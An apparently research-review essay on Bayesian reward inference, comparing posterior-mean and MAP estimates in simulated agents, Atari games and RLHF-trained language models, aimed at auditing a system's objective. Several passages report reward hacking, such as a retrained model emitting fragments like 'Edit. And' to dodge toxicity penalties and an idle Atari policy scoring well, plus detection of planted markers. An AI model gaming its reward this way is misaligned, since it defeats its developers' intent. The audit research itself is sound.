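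If β is known, however, the scale of the rewards contains information about the system. With β = 1, a candidate whose rewards differ by only 0.001 predicts almost random choices. After normalisation, it predicts choices as decisive as any other candidate's, unless the observer also multiplies its β by 0.001. For a planner, a reward of 20 may also mean that much more is at stake, and normalising would discard that information.

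Constants and potential-based shaping do not cause the same problem for the mean. If each candidate Rᵢ has its own shaping function Φᵢ, the average is

E[Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)] = E[Rᵢ(s, a, s′)] + γE[Φᵢ(s′)] − E[Φᵢ(s)]

which is the mean reward with the mean potential as shaping. The best policy is therefore the same.

Other summaries are less robust. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studies ensembles of reward models for language models. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to the rewards of all outputs for one prompt doesn't change how well a reward model fits the data, so each model in the ensemble may end up with a different constant. Suppose one model gives outputs p and q rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 3. If we add 10 to the first model's rewards, the minimum across models is higher for q, but if we add 10 to the second model's instead, it is higher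 for p. The mean is higher for q in both cases. The paper fixes the constants by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each training pair towards zero.

### Putting rewards into a standard form

Shaping can also inflate the posterior spread. In the earlier two-state world, one candidate gives rewards of 0 at A and 1 at B, and another gives −1 at A and 0 at B. If the two are equally likely, the variance of the reward is 0.25 at each state, even though both candidates have the same optimal policies.

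A canonical form replaces rewards that differ only by shaping with a single representative. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one as part of a distance between rewards called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC):

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action and S and S′ are random states, all drawn independently from distributions that the analyst chooses. With uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, both rewards in the two-state example become −0.45 for entering state A and 0.45 for entering state B, so the variance falls to zero. EPIC then compares two canonical rewards by their correlation, which doesn't change when either reward is multiplied by a positive constant.

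*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances with a broader canonical form. One version replaces a reward with each action's advantage, which is how much better it is to take that action once and then follow a fixed reference policy than to follow the policy throughout. This removes both shaping and trade-offs between outcomes, so the earlier lever gets the same canonical reward whether its two outcomes give rewards of 1 and 1 or 2 and 0. The next step divides the canonical reward by a norm, a measure of its overall size, unless the canonical reward is zero, in which case it stays at zero.

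Two rewards provably have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, a version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, the value lost by optimising one reward when the other is correct. The correlation for the EPIC distance was 0.778.

An auditor who wants predictions for a new environment should be careful with this broader form, because the lever's two rewards may lead to different behaviour there. EPIC's canonical form distinguishes the two rewards because it does not depend on the environment's transition probabilities.

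Both methods were designed to compare rewards, and averaging rewards raises a further problem. Putting rewards into STARC's canonical form is a linear step, so it gives the same result before or after averaging. Dividing each reward by its norm is not linear, and the choice of norm can change which option the average ranks first.

Suppose a system will choose once among four options, A to D. Two reward functions are equally likely. One gives 1 to A and 0 to the rest, and the other gives 1 to B and C and 0 to the rest. For a single choice, subtracting each reward function's average removes any constant added to all its rewards. The table shows the mean of the two resulting functions after each is divided by its size, for three measures of size.

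| Measure of size | Mean for A | Mean for B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Largest absolute value | 0 | 0.33 |
| Highest value minus lowest | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With the same posterior, A ranks first under one norm, B and C tie for first under another, and all three tie under the last. An auditor who reports a normalised mean should therefore check whether the ranking changes under other norms.

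## Which does better when the true objective is known?

Researchers who simulate an agent choose its reward themselves, so they can compare an inferred reward with the true one. They can measure the distance between the two sets of reward values. To measure the value lost, they find the best policy for the inferred reward and calculate how much less it earns under the true reward than the best possible policy does.

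Ramachandran and Amir's Theorem 3 implies that, in an ideal test, no plan loses less value on average than the best plan for the posterior mean reward. A test is ideal if the true reward is drawn from the observer's prior, the agent makes mistakes exactly as the likelihood describes, and the observer computes the posterior exactly.

Planning with the MAP estimate can still do better in many individual tests. In the loop example with the three added actions, planning with the mean reward earns 4.5 per step on average, and planning with the MAP reward earns 4.0. But the MAP planner does better whenever R1 is the true reward, which is 40% of the time. Even over ten such tests, it would have the higher average about 40% of the time.

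### One posterior, two summaries

Choi and Kim ran the cleanest comparison, using the same prior and the same Boltzmann likelihood for both the posterior mean and the MAP estimate. They computed the mean with Ramachandran and Amir's sampling method and the MAP estimate with their own uphill search. Their agent moves around a square grid, where 30% of its moves fail and take it in a random direction. They divided the grid into regions, each with its own reward weight drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The observer received ten runs of 50 steps each from an optimal agent. The table shows averages over ten such sets of runs.

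| Grid | Weights | Prior | Value lost, mean | Value lost, MAP | Distance from true weights, mean | Distance from true weights, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 36 | True (normal) | 2.21 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | True (normal) | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | True (normal) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | True (normal) | 0.90 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
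| 24 × 24 | 36 | Uniform | 1.38 | 0.13 | 3.27 | 4.45 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | Uniform | 0.80 | 0.57 | 5.67 | 8.46 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | Uniform | 0.35 | 1.63 | 3.78 | 5.68 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | Uniform | 2.24 | 1.34 | 7.89 | 10.50 |

With the true prior, the MAP estimate did better than the mean in all four cases. The gap in value was large only on the smaller grid with 36 weights, and was 0.13 or less in the other three. Choi and Kim give no spreads for these averages. A single set of runs on which the mean lost about 20 more than the MAP estimate could produce the large gap. Losses of that size are conceivable, since maximum-margin planning lost between 10 and 17 on average in the same four problems.

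With the uniform prior, Choi and Kim's MAP weights were further from the true weights in all four cases, and on the larger grid with 64 weights the MAP estimate also lost much more value. These results contradict their statement that the MAP estimate was "consistently better" on both measures. With this prior, the MAP weights may have reached the edge of the permitted range, as they did in the ten-pair example.

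### Did the sampler finish?

The results with the true prior are puzzling because the mean should lose less value than the MAP estimate in an ideal test. Chance may explain the smaller gaps. The likelihood was also slightly wrong, since the agent was optimal but the Boltzmann model gives some probability to mistakes. The same mismatch caused the mean's error in the five-state chain.

A third possibility is that the sampler stopped before its average had converged to the posterior mean. Choi and Kim's timing plots show that the sampler took much longer to settle than the MAP search, partly because it needed many more steps. They report no sampling results for their largest problems, with 576 and 1,024 weights. But stopping early doesn't easily explain the whole pattern, because it should do the most harm when there are many weights to explore, and with the true prior the mean did worst in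 the problem with the fewest weights.

In *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mandyam, Li and colleagues found that Ramachandran and Amir's sampling method needed several thousand steps to converge even on a 4 × 4 grid with a single rewarded cell. They compared it with two faster methods, a variational one that trains only once and their own, which estimates the likelihood from a library of behaviour by agents with known rewards, so it doesn't have to solve a new planning problem at each step.

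For the same amount of planning, rewards drawn from the older method's posterior led to a greater loss of value than rewards drawn from the new one's. Mandyam and colleagues attribute this partly to the older method taking too few sampling steps. The variational method needed little computation, but its losses stopped shrinking. In a simulated sepsis-treatment task, the new method again lost less value than the variational one, especially with fewer than 1,000 recorded decisions.

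These tests compare ways of computing a posterior, and they score individual draws from it instead of its mean or its peak. The new method also has an advantage because the library gives it information the others lack. The results do show that a test of the posterior mean is partly a test of the sampler used to compute it.

### Weights that look right

Weights close to the true ones do not guarantee a useful reward. In Choi and Kim's problem with 36 weights, maximum-margin planning came within 0.85 of the true weights, about as close as the mean and the MAP estimate with the true prior, but it lost 10.74 in value.

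The distances may be small because the true weights were small, so that any estimate near zero would score well. With 1,024 weights, maximum-margin planning and the MAP estimate were both 3.17 from the true weights. An estimate of zero for every weight would have been about 3.2 away if the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.1. Choi and Kim give 0.1 as the variance, which would put the all-zero estimate about 10 away, but it is hard to see how 500 recorded steps could then have determined 1,024 weights so accurately.

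Small differences between reward weights can also have a large effect on behaviour. In Choi and Kim's second experiment, a simulated car drives to a goal. The reward has one weight for the goal, one for leaving the track, and one for each of three speeds on the track. The expert driver's weights are 1 for the goal, 0.1 for high speed, and 0 for the rest.

| | Weight on the goal | Weight on high speed | Steps to the goal | Steps at high speed |
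|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.00 | 0.10 | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| MAP estimate | 1.00 | 0.29 | 24.8 | 16.0 |
| Posterior mean | 0.96 | 0.32 | 33.0 | 22.2 |

The two estimates were almost the same, but the policy for the mean reward took eight more steps to reach the goal, mostly because it spent longer driving fast. The difference was statistically significant over ten sets of training data. The prior for the goal weight peaked at the true value of 1, which helped the MAP estimate somewhat. For a second expert, which preferred low speed and avoided leaving the track, both estimates led to the correct policy.

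Someone who wanted to copy the fast driver should prefer the MAP estimate here. An auditor would reach the same wrong conclusions from the MAP estimate as from the average. Both overstate the driver's interest in speed about threefold, and both give leaving the track a weight of about −0.2, which suggests that the driver dislikes it.

Mandyam and colleagues got a similar result on a 5 × 5 grid with one rewarded cell. The posterior mean gave the highest reward to the correct cell and explained the recorded behaviour as well as the true reward did. However, the posterior mean was clearly wrong about at least two other cells.

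### Agents that make mistakes

In Ramachandran and Amir's own experiments, the posterior mean was closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's method, and the policy based on it lost less value. The experiments used random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states and rewards drawn from a normal distribution. Some agents learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the optimal policy, while others planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

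This comparison does not clearly show that the mean is better than the mode. Ramachandran and Amir's Theorem 2, which treats Ng and Russell's method as a MAP estimate, does not apply here because the agents were not optimal. The two methods also used different priors and measures of fit. The Boltzmann likelihood could treat some of the agents' choices as mistakes, which may have mattered more than averaging. A fair test would have included a MAP estimate with the same likelihood and uniform prior.

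Ramachandran and Amir checked their sampler on a problem with 16 states. They generated many rewards, kept the ones that led the agent to follow the same trajectory, and plotted them beside the sampled rewards for two of the states. They judged the two distributions very close.

### Five Atari games

In an Atari game, training a policy for one candidate reward can take more than ten hours on a graphics processor, so a sampler that has to do this at every step is impractical. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoided the problem with a method called Bayesian reward extrapolation, or Bayesian REX. It works from recordings of play that a person or program has ranked from worst to best:

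1. Train a neural network to turn each screen into a short list of features, and represent the reward as a weighted sum of them.
2. Add up the features over each recording. These totals never change, so the network has to process each recording only once.
3. Propose a set of weights, and use the Bradley-Terry model to compute how probable the rankings would be under those weights.
4. Accept or reject the proposal in the same way as PolicyWalk, and repeat.

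No step requires planning, and a laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes. The experimenters used 12 recordings of mediocre play, hid the score from the learner, and ranked the recordings by their true scores. They then trained one policy on the mean reward and another on the MAP reward.

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with better features. They trained the network on extra tasks, such as predicting the next screen, and replaced the uniform prior with one that ruled out a negative total reward for the worst recording. The next table gives the average true score over 30 games. T-REX is an earlier method that fits a single reward to the same rankings by maximum likelihood.

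| Game | Best recording | Mean, 2019 | MAP, 2019 | Mean, 2020 (as labelled) | MAP, 2020 (as labelled) | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 879 | 1,843 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 393 | 420 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 450 | 570 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 967 | 571 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

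In 2019 the MAP reward did better than the mean reward in four of the five games, though Space Invaders was nearly a tie. In the main table of the 2020 paper, the mean reward did better in three, but an appendix has the same scores with the two labels swapped. A second appendix table agrees with the main one about Enduro, but the text discussing it describes the MAP policy as better. It is therefore unclear which estimate did better in three games in the 2020 paper and which did better in two.

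Even with reliable labels, the results would not settle which method does better. The 30 games show how much a finished policy's score varies from one game to the next, but not how much the scores would change if the experimenters trained the policies again.

### A policy that does nothing

Brown and colleagues also used the posterior to evaluate policies without access to the true score. They computed each policy's total reward under thousands of sampled reward functions and reported the average and the 5th percentile, which 95% of the samples exceed. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, ranking four human demonstrations of equal length by either figure gave the correct order. In one of the demonstrations, the player moved and fired but tried not to hit anything.

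Long episodes were a weakness because, in several games, a player who does nothing can survive until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps, and a tiny reward at each step adds up to a large total. The next table compares doing nothing with the best of four policies that the experimenters had partly trained on the true score.

| Game | Policy | Average inferred reward | 5th percentile | True score |
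|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing has the highest average value. This average is also the policy's value under the mean reward, so a planner using the mean reward would choose doing nothing over the partly trained policy. Doing nothing earns only about a nineteenth as much per step as the partly trained policy, but it lasts more than 30 times as long. The 5th percentile reveals the problem because the long episode also multiplies a slight doubt about the reward per step into a very large loss.

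The warning was less reliable in other games. In Breakout, where the player has to release a ball and knock out bricks, the 5th percentile for doing nothing was slightly higher than for the weakest of the four trained policies. The best-playing policy had by far the worst 5th percentile. Brown and colleagues suggest that it looked risky because it hit the upper layers of bricks, which no player had reached in the ranked recordings. In Seaquest, doing nothing scored well on both measures.

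Adding recordings solved both problems. In Breakout, the experimenters added one recording of the idle policy, ranked below the original 12, and one of the good policy, ranked above them. The good policy's 5th percentile rose from −370 to 289, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. In Seaquest, adding one recording of idle play was enough.

Which method does better also depends on how the analyst sets up the inference. In Brown and Niekum's earlier version, which used different features and a uniform prior, the policy trained on the MAP reward in Breakout had the highest 5th percentile of the policies they tested, at 75.7.

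### Effects larger than the choice of estimate

Across these experiments, changing the prior, the likelihood or the features often mattered more than switching between the mean and the MAP estimate. In Choi and Kim's grids, switching changed the distance from the true weights by at most a factor of 1.5. Replacing the uniform prior with the true one reduced that distance by a factor of 3.8 to 6.5.

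Ramachandran and Amir also tested the effect of the prior, using simulated adventure games where an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. Similar situations tend to have similar rewards in these games. For instance, whether a door is locked doesn't change the value of picking up the treasure. A prior that took this similarity into account gave significantly more accurate reward estimates than a uniform or a normal prior.

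The likelihood can matter even more, because it can determine whether additional data helps. Brown and colleagues ran standard Bayesian IRL on 100 random grids of 36 cells and used the posterior mean throughout. With optimal demonstrations, the loss in value was 0.044 after two demonstrations and 0.006 after 30. With random movements, the loss was about 3 however many were provided, because the method assumed that the agent almost always chose the best action. Bayesian REX received the same kind of random movements, ranked by their true reward, and its loss fell from about 1.8 with two of them to 0.006 with 30.

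Brown and colleagues trained the features for the Atari games in three ways. In Beam Rider, scores were below 200 when the network learned only from tasks such as predicting the next screen, around 4,000 when it learned only from the rankings, and above 5,500 when it learned from both. Switching between the mean and the MAP reward changed the score in that game by at most 460.

All of these experiments measured success in the environment where the agent had acted. Ramachandran and Amir ended their paper by asking how well an inferred reward would hold up under different transition probabilities. An auditor would need to know this, but the paper doesn't answer it.

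## What has been found on language models?

As with simulated agents, researchers test reward inference on language models by training a model on a known reward and trying to recover that reward from the model's outputs. They usually train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores each output and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward model normally learns from human judgements, but several of these studies use an existing toxicity classifier instead.

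The observer gives the same prompts to the model before and after RLHF, pairs the outputs, and looks for a reward that favours the output from the model after RLHF. Most of the methods return one reward. Bou and colleagues infer a probability distribution over rewards, so their results are the most relevant to whether a distribution helps.

### Sixty rewards from one training run

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied a maximum-margin method to two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, after training them to write less toxic text. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the model's internal representation of a text, plus a constant. For each pair of outputs, one toxic and one non-toxic, let x be the reward of the non-toxic output minus the reward of the toxic one. The loss is −x if x is positive and −2x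 if it is negative, so a wrongly ranked pair counts double.

Minimising this loss alone would produce an extreme reward. Suppose two pairs have x = 3 and x = −1, which gives a total loss of −3 + 2 = −1. Doubling every weight lowers the loss to −2, and multiplying the weights by 100 lowers it to −100. Keeping the weights finite therefore requires a separate constraint, which in the general form of the algorithm is a limit on their overall size.

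On 500 labelled comments, half of them toxic, the recovered reward classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, both slightly better than the reward used in RLHF. A perfect copy of that reward would have matched its accuracy, mistakes included, so accuracy on human labels measures how well the recovered reward detects toxicity, not how well the method recovered the objective. Some of the accuracy may also come from the labels rather than the model's behaviour, because each round of fitting drew toxic and non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, the same size as the labelled training set.

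Joselowitz and colleagues then used the recovered rewards to retrain the original models. For the smaller model, the chance of a toxic output was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after RLHF with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The original RLHF had barely changed the larger model, so matching that result was an easy test. When the original RLHF had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was no better than guessing, and retraining on it raised the chance of a toxic output to 16.5%.

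To study ambiguity, Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 training passes and treated the results as 60 reward models. Eight classified comments about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They regard this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task or combine several.

Much of the variety may be harmless, however, because adding a constant can turn a reward for non-toxic text into a penalty for toxic text without changing which scores higher. In one of the failed runs, toxic sentences received an average reward of about 406 and non-toxic ones about 407, so almost all of each average was a constant that comparing pairs cannot determine. The 60 rewards also came from successive stages of one run, so their differences show the path of training, which may be much narrower or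 wider than the range of plausible rewards.

### Concentrating on the difficult pairs

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on "failures", pairs of outputs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their reward is the sum of two parts. One learns from every pair and the other only from failures, for which the preferred output must outscore the other by a wider margin. They used 20,000 pairs for each model, and their largest model had 410 million parameters.

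They prove that a wider margin on failures leaves a smaller set of permitted rewards, but most of the other explanations remain. As with Komanduru and Honorio's margin, any reward that ranks every pair correctly can meet the requirement if its weights are scaled up enough, so the wider margin excludes such a reward only when its weights are too small. If the original rule allowed ties, the new one also excludes rewards that tie on a failure, including the trivial reward of zero.

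The extra emphasis can still change the result in practice, because if no reward ranks every pair correctly, the method has to weigh some mistakes more heavily than others. The table gives results for Pythia-410M. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen non-toxic text gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen toxic one. The distance runs from 0 to 2 and is a simplified version of STARC, which centres and rescales the two sets of scores before comparing them.

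| Method | How it finds failures | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | Not used | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | Not used | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin | Toxicity labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy | Toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin | Small or negative margins | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy | Small or negative margins | 0.922 | 0.822 |

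Patel and colleagues write that finding failures from margins gave the lowest distance, but in their table it gave the highest. If the table is right, the reward that best separated toxic from non-toxic text was further from the true reward than the reward from either standard method. For normally distributed scores, a distance of 0.628 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.80, and a distance of 0.822 to about 0.66. The versions that came closest to the true reward used toxicity labels, which an auditor who doesn't know the objective would not have.

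Retraining gave a more favourable result. About 6% of a model's outputs were toxic after retraining with the new method's reward, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. One remaining risk, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge, is that the detoxified model sometimes writes the more toxic output by chance. A method that is made to fit such pairs will learn something false from them. Their method also did no better than the standard ones, and sometimes slightly worse, when few pairs contrasted a toxic output with a non-toxic one.

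### A reward for the change in behaviour

RLHF usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this fact to derive a likelihood. If training finds the best possible policy, then

π_after(o | p) ∝ π_before(o | p) × exp(R(p, o) / β)

where p is the prompt, o is the output and β is now the strength of the penalty. Rearranging gives

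R(p, o) = β log(π_after(o | p) / π_before(o | p)) + c(p)

where c(p) depends only on the prompt. For example, if β = 1 and RLHF made one output four times as likely and another half as likely, the first has a reward higher by ln 8, or about 2.1.

The method needs only samples from the trained model and the original. It mixes one output from the trained model with four from the original and trains a reward network to identify the trained model's output. The probability of choosing an output is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If there is only one output from each model, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1. Bou and colleagues use that formula for their pairs. The derivation shows why it can make sense even though nobody compared the two outputs.

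Beigi and colleagues tested the method with five known reward models and a 7-billion-parameter language model. The recovered reward agreed with the true one on 84% to 88% of pairs. The rank correlation between the two rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of at least 0.89 in every case. Agreement was also good among the highest-scoring outputs, where reward hacking is most likely. Between 89% and 93% of the outputs in one reward's top tenth were also in the other's top tenth.

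They then trained a new policy on each recovered reward. In a comparison of methods, the new policy achieved about 94% of the gain in true reward that the original RLHF had produced. But the KL divergence between its outputs and the RLHF model's was still about half what it had been for the untrained model. Two policies can earn similar rewards and still behave differently in ways the reward doesn't measure.

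Beigi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the only remaining ambiguity is the constant for each prompt. This is much less ambiguity than in a task with many steps, because an output has no later states whose rewards could offset one another. However, the proof assumes that RLHF reached its optimum. If training stopped early, the formula still describes how behaviour changed, but the resulting reward may differ from the one used in training. The data also provide little information about outputs that neither model is likely to produce.

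A more serious limit for an auditor is that the method explains only the difference between two models. If both flatter users equally often, the method assigns no reward to flattery, however important it is to the final model's behaviour. Any method that relies on pairs from before and after training has the same limit.

### What the Alignment Auditor recovered

Bou and colleagues' approach, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, uses the same kind of pairs but keeps a distribution over rewards. Their main test uses prompts that often lead to toxic text, with continuations of about 20 tokens. They compute the text features for the reward by averaging the language model's internal states over each output, then standardise the features and keep them fixed.

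They start with a normal prior centred on zero and use the mean-field approximation. They split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The table shows the results after five rounds for Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the helpfulness test, a reward model that scores helpfulness replaces the toxicity classifier.

| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
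|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| AUC for single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

For toxicity, the larger model's reward was much better at classifying single texts and slightly better at ranking pairs. For helpfulness, model size made almost no difference.

An accuracy of 75% on pairs is hard to interpret because the correct answer is defined as the output that the detoxified model wrote, whether or not it is less toxic. Even on high-risk prompts, the original models wrote toxic text only about 12% to 26% of the time, so in most pairs neither output is likely to be toxic, and the true reward would also score below 100%. The toxicity classifier's accuracy on the same pairs would be a better standard.

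Bou and colleagues also say that the predictions for pairs are well calibrated, meaning that outputs given an 80% chance of being preferred are preferred about 80% of the time. They report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), of 0.053. If the reward ranks a pair wrongly, it gives the preferred output a probability below 0.5, which makes the squared difference for that pair at least 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs ranked wrongly, the Brier score should therefore be at least 0.062, so the two reported figures cannot describe the same predictions on the same pairs. The mismatch may arise because they recalibrated some probabilities before scoring them.

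By the third round, at least half of the predictions for pairs were nearly certain. If those were well calibrated, nearly all of them would be correct, and the rest would have to be little better than chance for overall accuracy to be only 75%.

### Why did the posterior shrink?

Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance. Because their approximation treats the weights as independent, this is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, and halving one weight's variance lowers it by 0.69. For the 1B model, it was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 0.760 and 0.752. They conclude that sequential updating makes the reward much more identifiable.

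But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior however the analyst divides the data. If D₁ and D₂ are two batches, then

P(R | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(D₂ | R) × P(D₁ | R) × P(R)

and a single update on both batches multiplies exactly the same terms. The drop from −196 to −897 must therefore come from a difference in the amount of data, the optimisation or the approximation.

The amount of data could explain most of the difference between the log-determinants of −196 and −897. Suppose the 1B model has 2,048 features and the prior variance is 1. A log-determinant of −196 then means that the precision of a typical weight (one divided by its variance) has risen from 1 to about 1.10. If each round added the same amount of precision, five times as much data would raise it to about 1.50. The log-determinant would then be about −833, close to the reported −897.

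Bou and colleagues do not say whether the single-round test used all the data or one-fifth of it. When they discuss retraining, they call the round 1 result single-round inference, which suggests one-fifth. But they report that accuracy rose over the five rounds, which does not fit with a single-round accuracy slightly above the final one.

If the single-round test did use all the data, extra optimisation may explain the drop. Each of the five rounds had its own 3,000 steps, so the sequential version may have had 15,000 steps in total, against 3,000 for the single round. The approximation can also add some false precision. In the earlier ten-pair example, a normal approximation to all ten pairs at once gives the weight on A a variance of 0.42, while processing the pairs two at a time, with a new approximation each time, gives 0.36. A single round with all the data and 15,000 steps would show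 how much of the drop is due to sequential updating rather than extra optimisation.

A log-determinant of −897 also leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 2,048 features and a prior variance of 1, a typical weight still has e^(−897/2048), or about 65%, of its prior variance. Bou and colleagues state neither the number of features nor the prior variance, so the 65% depends on these assumed values. With a larger prior variance, the same log-determinant would mean that the data had removed more of the uncertainty.

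The number of features also affects comparisons between models. The 8B model's internal representation has 4,096 coordinates, so its log-determinant sums over twice as many weights as the 1B model's. Bou and colleagues treat the 8B model's lower log-determinant as evidence that its reward is more identifiable, but on the same assumptions, a typical weight keeps about 73% of its prior variance, more than in the 1B model.

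They also suggest that the posterior would widen if new pairs conflicted with earlier ones. In this model it can't, provided the optimisation has converged, because every informative pair adds precision whichever output the system chose. Conflicting choices can even add more precision than consistent ones. In the ten-pair example, the variance is 0.42 if the system always picks the output with more A, but about 0.29 if it picks each kind of output five times. The even split is strong evidence for a weight near zero, whereas ten consistent choices leave the size of the weight unclear. A steadily shrinking posterior therefore shows that data is accumulating, not that the model of the reward is correct.

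### Retraining on the posterior mean

The most practical test retrained the original 1B model using the posterior mean as the reward. With the mean from round 1, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", which is a form of reward hacking. With the means from rounds 2 to 5, its outputs were fluent and stayed on topic, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

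Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the narrower posterior. But the retraining uses only the mean, which is a single reward function, so the posterior's width does not directly affect the retrained model. If each round added new pairs, the later means were based on at least twice as much data as the first. A point estimate fitted to the same additional data might have improved just as much.

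The paper reports no MAP baseline, although penalised logistic regression would easily provide one. The mean of the paper's normal approximation is also its peak, so adding that baseline would compare two ways of finding a centre for the same posterior. The two methods could give different centres, but the results for pair accuracy and retraining don't show that averaging over rewards was necessary.

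A test that used the spread would subtract a multiple of the reward's standard deviation from its mean during retraining. If the fragments were unlike anything in the recorded pairs, their rewards should have been uncertain, and the penalty might have discouraged them even in round 1.

### Unusual text and planted markers

An auditor can also use the posterior spread as a warning that a prediction is unreliable. Bou and colleagues divide a prediction's total uncertainty into the part that would remain if the reward were known and the epistemic part, which comes from disagreement between plausible rewards.

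For example, suppose two rewards are equally likely. If both give an output a 50% chance of being preferred, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and none of it is epistemic. If one gives 95% and the other 5%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but about 0.71 bits are epistemic, meaning that learning which reward is right would remove them. An observer who sees only the average cannot distinguish the two cases.

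The warning was tested by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts and trying to detect the affected outputs. The test compared three scores, with between 20% and 50% of the outputs marked. In the table, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score used to detect marked outputs | AUC |
|---|---|
| Toxicity of the output | 0.55–0.58 |
| Posterior mean reward | 0.63–0.71 |
| Posterior variance of the reward | 0.86–0.88 |

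The variance clearly detected the markers best, and a MAP estimate alone would not have provided it. But the detection may have had little to do with the system's objective. For a weighted-sum reward with independent weights, the variance for an output o is

Var[R(o)] = Σᵢ sᵢ² φᵢ(o)²

where φᵢ(o) is the value of feature i and sᵢ² is the posterior variance of its weight. The features are standardised, so a text with average features has a value of zero for each. If all the weights have the same variance, Var[R(o)] is proportional to the squared distance between the text and the average training text.

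This would be true even before the observer had seen any behaviour, because the prior gives every weight the same variance. Suppose every feature of a marked text is 10% further from average than the same feature of an ordinary text. Under the prior, the variance of the marked text's reward is 21% higher. If the data then reduce the variance of every weight to 65% of its prior value, it is still 21% higher. Real data will reduce the variance of some weights more than others, but the score will still mostly reflect how unusual the text is unless those differences are large.

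The same reasoning applies to the correlation of 0.989 between the reward variance and a text's Mahalanobis distance from the training data. This distance accounts for how the features vary and how they are related. In a linear model, the variance grows with this distance by construction, so the correlation should be high. Bou and colleagues instead interpret it as confirmation that the model is aware of its own uncertainty.

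The warning could still be useful, since an auditor should trust an inferred reward less on unfamiliar text. But the test lacks a comparison with a detector that measures distance from the average training text without using the reward. If that detector found the markers equally well, inferring a posterior would have added nothing to this test. The experimenters added the markers themselves, and the audited model had not learned to value them, so detecting them is different from detecting a shortcut in the model's objective.

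### Can a posterior curb over-optimisation?

Over-optimisation occurs when training finds outputs that score well with a reward model without being better. In principle, a Bayesian reward model could reduce it by giving lower scores to outputs whose reward is uncertain, and Yang and colleagues trained such models for this purpose in 2024. *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. This is to be expected, partly because reward models fitted to the same data can make the same errors, and their agreement then makes a wrong score look reliable.

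More recent work does not show whether the posterior spread helps. Cai and colleagues' 2025 method also learns a distribution over rewards, but they designed it to model the reward of each output directly, instead of only the difference between two outputs, and to avoid assuming that all the reward arrives at the end of the text. Bou and colleagues used only the mean, so their 2026 retraining experiment did not test the spread.

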